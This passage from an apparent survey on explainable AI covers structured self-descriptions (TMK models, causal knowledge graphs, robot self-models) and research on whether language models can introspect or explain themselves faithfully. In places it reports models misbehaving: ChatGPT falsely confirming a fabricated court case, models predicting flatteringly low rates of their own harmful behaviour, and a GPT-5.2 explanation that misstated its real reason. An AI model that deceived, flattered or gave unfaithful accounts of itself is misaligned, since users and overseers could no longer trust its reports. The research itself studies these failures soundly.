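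The trial covered only part of what people want to know. Before building AskJill, the researchers held focus groups with 15 people, most of them likely users, and collected 52 questions. Only 18 were about vocabulary or tasks, the two categories that AskJill handles. Another ten were about how tasks get done. Goel and colleagues plan to add Skillsync's methods, and they acknowledge that AskJill can't explain individual decisions. A user can learn what an alignment score is but not why her training plan got a low one. The researchers suggest keeping a trace of each decision, as one of Goel's systems did in the 1990s.

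Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, used a TMK model that does include methods. The TMK model describes VERA, a program in which students build and simulate models of ecosystems. VERA's core developers wrote the TMK model by hand from the software's documentation, then manually converted it into a machine-readable file. Its top task is to finish an ecology experiment, and the subtasks are to edit a model or to finish a simulation.

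The question-answering module, Ask-TMK, relies on the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sushri and colleagues follow one question through it, about how best to use VERA's output:

1. The language model classifies the question. "How" questions about procedures go to the tasks and methods only. This question goes to the general class, so the program loads all three parts of the TMK model.
2. A similarity search picks the four entries closest to the question. They are the entries for Ask-TMK itself (65.16%), the ecology model (65.04%), the what-if experiment (64.32%) and the user (63.24%).
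3. The language model writes an answer from these entries and refines it. It advises the student to analyse the simulation results, change parameters and run what-if experiments.

The closest match was the entry for the explanation module, which has little to do with the question, and the four scores are less than two percentage points apart. The answer is sensible but general. The what-if experiments it recommends are also about ecosystems, so they show what would happen to a population of animals, not what VERA would have done with another input.

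Sushri and colleagues put 66 questions to Ask-TMK and rated each answer high, medium or low on recall, precision and accuracy. Of the 198 ratings, 197 were high and one was medium. But the developer of Ask-TMK gave the ratings, another researcher reviewed only some of them, and no students took part. Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the system may have influenced both the questions and the ratings. One of the questions was why a simulation had given its particular output, and the answer was rated high on all three measures. But as Sushri and colleagues describe it, Ask-TMK receives only the question and searches a model written in advance, so it can describe how simulations work in general but has no record of the student's own run.

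The same format can describe course material instead of a system. *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI* (2025) uses TMK models to represent skills that an online course teaches, such as planning how a robot should paint a ladder and a ceiling.

TMK suits software that people designed step by step, because somebody knows the steps. The developers of a neural network can record its goal and training data, but no documentation exists from which to write its method. For example, a TMK entry for the language model inside Ask-TMK could list the model's inputs and outputs, but would have to omit how it turns one into the other.

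### Putting causal effects on the links

Jaimini and Sheth want knowledge graphs to support intervention and counterfactual questions. They object that existing graphs reduce causation to a single link labelled "causes". In their proposal, CausalKG, a causal link can involve a treatment, an outcome and a mediator between them, and it carries up to three numbers. Each number answers a different question about a change in the treatment:

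- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the mediator responds as it normally would.
- The natural direct effect is the change when the mediator stays where it was.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the treatment stays where it was, and the mediator moves to the value it would have taken.

Suppose the refused applicant's income rises from 2,000 to 4,000 euros. The direct effect is the 26-point rise in her score when repayments are held at 300. The indirect effect is the 10-point rise when income is held at 2,000 and repayments fall to 200, as they would if she earned 4,000. These effects add up to 36 points, but the total effect is 34 because income and debt interact in the formula.

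An ordinary triple cannot include the size of a causal effect, so CausalKG uses an extension of the format in which a whole triple can be the subject of another. The graph can then contain ((income, affects, score), has total effect, 34). To build a CausalKG, researchers start with a causal graph and data from the field, add causal relations to the field's ontology, and estimate the effects from the data.

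Jaimini and Sheth illustrate this with car collisions. A distracted driver or a slippery road leads to a sudden lane change, which can lead to a collision. They drew up the causal graph and the corresponding knowledge graph, and write that they estimated the effects from driving data. They also list questions to answer with the graph, such as whether phone use or the slippery road caused a collision. They report no answers and no test of whether the answers would be right, so the reasoning remains a proposal. A later paper, *HyperCausalLP* (2024), instead uses the mediators in a causal knowledge graph to predict further causal links.

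CausalKG also describes the field in which a model is used. Jaimini and Sheth distinguish explaining that field from explaining the model, and they choose the field. Their graph could help explain why cars collide, but not why a self-driving car's software changed lanes.

The question about phone use is a counterfactual about one collision, so average effects can't answer it. To answer such questions, a graph needs the equations, as the loan graph did.

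### An explanation as a change in someone's beliefs

An attribution is the same whoever reads it. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, work with a definition in which the reader matters. Görschwin Fey, Martin Fränzle and Rolf Drechsler proposed it in 2022 for technical systems that explain themselves. It has three ingredients: a model $M$ of how the system behaves, beliefs $B$ about the situation, and a target $T$, which is the event that needs explaining. The addressee $A$, who may be a person or another machine, can't derive $T$ from her own model and beliefs. An explanation $X$ is whatever closes the gap:

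$$M_A,\, B_A + X \models T.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that $T$ follows from what is on the left. Suppose the applicant knows the bank's formula and its threshold of 55 but thinks her form shows repayments of 150 euros. She would expect a score of 55 and a loan. The explanation she needs is that the form shows 300. Because this contradicts one of her beliefs, it has to replace that belief rather than be added to it. The framework's notation for this is $B_A \oplus X$, and its term for such an explanation is "counterfactual explanation". Someone who knows what is on the form but has never heard of the threshold would need the threshold as the explanation.

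The formula alone doesn't require $X$ to be true. The refusal would also follow from the rule "The bank refuses everyone who earns 2,000 euros", which is false because the bank lends to customers on that income who repay 150. In the framework, the system derives $X$ from its own model and beliefs, so the explanation can be no more reliable than they are.

Dominik and Drechsler take the model from a system's specification, which engineers write as short scenarios that state a situation, an action and the result. In their example, a program on a simulated processor tries to store numbers at memory addresses 0, 12, 24 and 34, and only the last attempt raises an error. To explain the error, the method finds three scenarios that end in it and picks the one that has most in common with what the program did, the scenario for storing a 32-bit word. That scenario requires an address divisible by four,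 and 34 leaves a remainder of 2. The explanation also includes the fact that address 24 caused no error and a recommendation to use only multiples of four.

This method answers "why?", "what if?" and "what should I do?" because the scenario contains a condition that a program can evaluate. Dominik and Drechsler note that the answers describe the specification, so they apply to the processor only if it follows the specification closely enough. The two researchers worked through two cases and left larger ones to future research. Their method also needs engineers who can express the behaviour they want as exact conditions. Developers of image classifiers can't do this, which is usually why they train a network.

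Robotics has a similar idea called model reconciliation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes it as bringing a person's model of the task closer to the robot's with as few changes as possible. In one such system, the robot keeps an estimate of what its human partner thinks the plan is, and explains itself only when that estimate differs from its own plan.

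### Self-models in robots and self-adaptive systems

A self-model is an explicit representation of a system's own goals, parts and workings. Engineers have proposed self-models for smart homes, ferries and other systems that adjust their own behaviour while running. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies and judged that 24 were about self-explaining systems. They require an explanation to name the important features, at least one reason and the steps that led to the behaviour, and the system must produce it while in use. They excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP because a ranking of features meets only the first of these requirements.

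Beyer and colleagues also define six levels. At Level 1, a user can call up an explanation. At Level 2, the system recognises by itself that its behaviour needs explaining. Level 3 adapts explanations to different audiences, and Level 4 refines them in conversation. Only Level 5 includes what-if questions. Five working systems in the review reach Level 2, and none goes further. Of the 24, 11 are mainly concepts or theories. One concept aims at Level 4, though the review's text and summary table differ on which. The search left out education, so AskJill and VERA are not among the 105. Both answer only when a user asks, so they could reach Level 1 at most.

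How much of this counts as self-explanation depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires the explaining system and the explained system to be the same. Beyer and colleagues accept a separate explaining component because it becomes part of a larger system. One design they describe, for smart homes, has small components that each observe a device and a central component that combines their reports into an answer. Another design, which has not been implemented, traces each action back to the requirement it serves, much as the loan graph links the refusal to the goal of limiting losses.

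Robots offer the best examples of self-models that can answer what-if questions. Many robots plan with a language that lists each action's preconditions and effects. Marfil and colleagues point out that such a list is a causal model. In one system, a person can ask why the robot did one thing instead of another, such as taking the lift instead of the stairs. The program then adds the constraint that the robot must take the stairs and plans again, so the person can compare the two plans. If the plan with the stairs takes ten minutes longer, that explains why the robot took the lift.

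The robot's planner uses this description to decide what to do, whereas VERA would run the same way if its TMK model were wrong or missing. But the planner's description covers only high-level actions. It doesn't describe the other software, often neural networks, that recognises the lift and steers towards it.

Marfil and colleagues place nine ways of representing a robot's knowledge on Pearl's hierarchy. Six reach interventions and three reach counterfactuals. The only ontology among the nine, which describes collaboration between robots and people, is one of the six. They also quote a stricter idea of self-understanding, which requires a system to represent what is missing from its own knowledge. One of the nine comes close, storing facts about particular rooms and objects, general knowledge about what actions do, and a further layer of possible causes when an action fails.

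A robot could also use a simulator as a self-model. Marfil and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a box behind a person when it hits a pothole it hadn't detected, and the box falls. Its simulator had predicted a smooth ride, so the sensor readings don't match the prediction. The robot then lists possible causes, replays the last few seconds in the simulator with each one, and keeps the cause whose simulated readings come closest to the real ones. It could store this explanation and tell it to the person. Marfil and colleagues describe many of the problems as open, above all how to translate between the simulator's numbers and the symbols in which the robot stores its knowledge.

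### What structure adds to a list of scores

The eight links contain no attributions, so the refused applicant can't learn from them whether her income or her debt mattered more. But they do show how each thing relates to the decision. Income can matter to a bank because it is an input to the model, because it appears in the training data, or because a separate rule refers to it. A graph can label each of these relations differently, which a single score for income doesn't do.

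Named relations let people query many decisions at once. A regulator could search the graph for every refusal by model version 3, or every model trained on records that include sex. If the bank finds an error in the 2022 records, it can follow two links from those records to all the decisions that may be affected. Attribution charts can't support such searches unless someone has also recorded where each chart came from.

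A program can also check a graph for contradictions. Suppose the ontology requires every decision to have exactly one model version, and every version to use only the inputs registered for it. If the record of a decision made by version 3 lists the applicant's postcode as an input, but postcode isn't registered for that version, the program can report the conflict. It can't determine which entry is wrong, and it won't detect a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the graph.

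Feature attributions don't represent goals. The bank's model predicts defaults, and its lending rule is meant to limit losses. An applicant who thinks the bank should also give people a first chance to build a credit history disagrees with the bank's goals, and no analysis of $f$ would show her that.

A knowledge graph can include feature attributions. For example, the link from decision 17 to the applicant's income could record the income's attribution of −23.5 and specify that this is a marginal Shapley value, calculated with all the bank's customers as the baseline. Readers would then know which version of the attribution they were seeing.

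## Whether a structured self-description is true of the system

A system's description of itself can explain the system to people only if the description is true. The argument for providing one is that people can read and query it, but that doesn't make it true. Suppose the bank replaces model version 3 with version 4 and raises the threshold for a loan to 60, but nobody edits the graph. A query for the lending rule still returns "lend at 55 or more". The answer is as clear as before, and the graph contains no contradiction that a program could report. The bank will refuse an applicant who relies on this answer and scores 57.

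A self-description leaves out most of the system's detail, so it is a simpler model of the system. Like a surrogate, it can predict the wrong outputs or list the wrong steps.

### Deriving the description from the code

The bank's program consists of a formula and a rule, so the bank could avoid the outdated threshold by having a script read both from the source code after every change and write them into the graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that rule-based systems can show the rule they executed, whereas a language model's computation is highly nonlinear.

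A neural network's designers know its code, but the code covers only how to combine inputs with weights and how to adjust the weights during training. How the network separates good borrowers from bad ones depends on the weights, which nobody chose. A script could copy the code and all the weights into a description that was true and current, but nobody could read billions of multiplications. A readable description therefore has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main sources.

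| Source | What it can show | How it goes wrong | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' documents | Purpose, training data, intended rules | They describe the plan, and the network may have learned something else | They stay the same until someone edits them |
| Execution logs | What the system received, ran and returned in one case | They omit whatever nobody chose to record | They remain true of the old version only |
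| Analysis of internals | Some of the steps between input and output | The analyst's simplified model may work differently from the network | Researchers have to repeat the analysis |
| The system's own reports | Possibly internal states that outsiders can't easily measure | They may be plausible text with no connection to those states | They may describe the old behaviour or the new |

Designers are the best source for what they intended a system to do, but the system may do something else. The bank's graph lists the model's goal as predicting who will fail to repay. If the training records marked a default only when the bank sued, the network learned to predict lawsuits, and the graph is wrong even though the designers were honest.

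Even a complete log can explain little. A program could store every activation in the network during one decision, but finding out which activations mattered requires knowing what the output would have been if they had been different, and a record of one run doesn't contain that.

Analyses of a network's internals, such as attribution graphs, can become outdated when the network is retrained. Like the bank's two possible programs, the old and new versions could behave almost identically but take different internal steps, so comparing their outputs would not reveal that the old description of the steps had become false.

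### Sarkar's objection

A language model can answer questions about itself in plain words, so its own reports are the easiest source to use. Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that these answers are not explanations. When a user asks why a model gave some output, the model runs again and generates more text. A true account of the mechanism would refer to the weights, activations or training data behind the first output. If the second run has no access to these, Sarkar argues, its text can't reflect them. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. One of his examples is a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. The case didn't exist, but ChatGPT answered that it was real and that legal databases contained it.

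Sarkar's argument depends on the assumption about access. While a language model writes an explanation, its attention layers can draw on internal states it computed for the earlier text, including its own answer. So some information about the first run is available, and experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it.

A description can be grounded in a model's actual behaviour and still be false. Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations because software generates them from that behaviour. The surrogate that attributed half of a person's risk score to group membership was also generated from the program's own scores, yet the program never read the group field. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example of a true description that lacks this grounding, in which a model says it is a transformer-based language model because it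 was trained to say so. Grounding still matters for a self-description, because nothing makes an ungrounded report change when the system does.

### Placing a concept in a model's internal state

Lindsey tested whether reports are grounded by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. The experiment, on Anthropic's Claude models, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept.
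2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the numbers for the concept to the activations at that layer while the model processes the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released model reported one. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

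Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain a past output. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into an answer where it made no sense, then asked Opus 4.1 whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its explanation therefore depended on an earlier internal state, a dependence that Sarkar's argument rules out. The explanation was also false, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

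These results show only that reports can be grounded. About four in five trials failed even under the best conditions. Lindsey adds that the models may have invented much of what they wrote about an injection, such as how it felt, and that models don't undergo concept injection in ordinary use.

Experiments on models with public weights have since examined how detection works. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features that respond to a disturbance by suppressing other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits the finding in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete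 words such as "apple".

How researchers ask also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that denied injections by default. When they gave it a document beforehand arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In the Gemma experiments, removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

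Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections into their activations specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Given a choice between "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B labelled many of these trials as injections too. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, even when the options included a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, because outsiders can't modify those models' internals.

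Even perfect detection would contribute little to a self-description, which has to describe how the system reaches its answers. None of these experiments had models explain this, and Lindsey notes that models can describe inaccurately how they do arithmetic.

### Whether a system knows more about itself than others do

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection requires more than a correct report with the right cause. Suppose an experimenter measures a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore say that a system introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use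 with the same amount of computation or less.

Researchers tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. The models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, other models judged the same sentences. The models that had written them were no more accurate than the others, and neither group did better than chance.

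Sampling temperature is hard for a language model to introspect on. The software applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network's only record of the setting is the words that came out. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can report states inside the network.

Studies disagree on whether models trained to explain themselves do so better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explained their own internal features better than other models trained to explain those same features, including more capable ones. A model also explained another model's features better when the two were more similar, so the advantage may come from sharing an internal format with the model being explained. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen,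 Ong and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models with no special training to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates.

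| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves contained no detectable model-specific knowledge. The answers were also flattering, because when a high rate was harmful, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

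A description of a system can be true without privileged access to its workings. An auditor who has tested a bank's model thoroughly may describe it better than the model could. Privileged access matters for deciding whether to ask the system to describe itself, since without such access another model with the same information could describe it instead.

### Reports that follow retraining

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that they became better at predicting the recorded behaviour. But the training also shifted how the models behaved, so their self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

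Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this lag can be avoided. They trained a language model to answer whether removing a cue from a prompt would change its response. In one task, the cue was a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question. The training answers came from the original model and stayed fixed, while a penalty discouraged the model's behaviour from drifting. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, so for some prompts the old and new behaviour required different explanations. On those prompts, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

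The explanations also followed changes from other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer a set of nonsense questions without training it on explanations for them. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A version without this extra training predicted those effects only at chance. Altering activations inside the hint-trained model tended to change its answers and explanations together, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places altered. This is evidence of the grounding that Sarkar thought impossible.

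Each model learned to answer only one type of question about one type of cue, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training would work as well. In a further experiment, the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. A bank could put a trained model's answers into its graph, but it would have to ask the model again after each retraining.

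### Testing a description by its predictions

People can test a self-description whatever its source:

1. Specify an intervention, such as a different entry on a form or a new value for an internal part.
2. Predict the result from the description before anyone carries out the intervention.
3. Carry it out and record what happens.
4. Compare the accuracy of many such predictions with the accuracy of predictions made without the description.

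The bank's graph uses the old threshold of 55. It predicts that the refused applicant would get the loan if her income entry were 3,200 euros, because her score would be 55.6. Version 4 has a threshold of 60 and would refuse her even if the formula were unchanged, so a single trial shows that the graph's rule is outdated. A graph with only the link (income, raises, score) would pass this trial, but it would add little to what most people already assume about banks.

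Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put step 4 into a formula:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of a system's decisions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the observer predicts 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanation misleads the observer. Mayne and colleagues liken a language model's explanation to a LIME or SHAP explanation because each is a simple model of a complicated one.

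One study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in at most two features. Five other models predicted each tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation for the first. The explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. These results seem to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's, but the tasks differ. A model's reasons for one decision can help predict a similar decision even if the model can't forecast its general tendencies.

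Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A graph with the link (decision, applied rule, "take no active measures") would have been easy to read but would have given the wrong reason for the decision.

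Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar test to tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions. They collected real mistakes and looked for edits that removed them. For example, a Gemma model misread the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A separate AI agent then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. None of the three tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely that one caused the other. The agent could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't cover methods that intervene on the network.

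The choice of comparison in step 4 can decide the result. The answers from Blandfort and Pawar's models would have looked like evidence of self-knowledge if nobody had asked the same question about AI agents in general. A self-description should therefore also be tested against a description of a similar system.

Changing inputs tests only what a description implies about outputs. If the bank's graph lists an interaction term as a step, testing that step means overwriting the term in the program and checking whether the score changes as predicted. Experiments on the finished model can't confirm other links, such as the claim that its training data covered 2020 to 2024 or the purpose its designers had in mind. Only the designers or their records can confirm that purpose.

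The papers on AskJill, Ask-TMK and CausalKG don't report a test of this kind on their structured descriptions. Correct answers to users' questions can't replace such a test, because an answer can match the stored description even when the description is wrong about the software. VERA, the program Ask-TMK describes, would be convenient to test first because its developers can change it. They could use the written tasks and methods to predict what would happen if one step failed, then disable that step and compare the result with the prediction.
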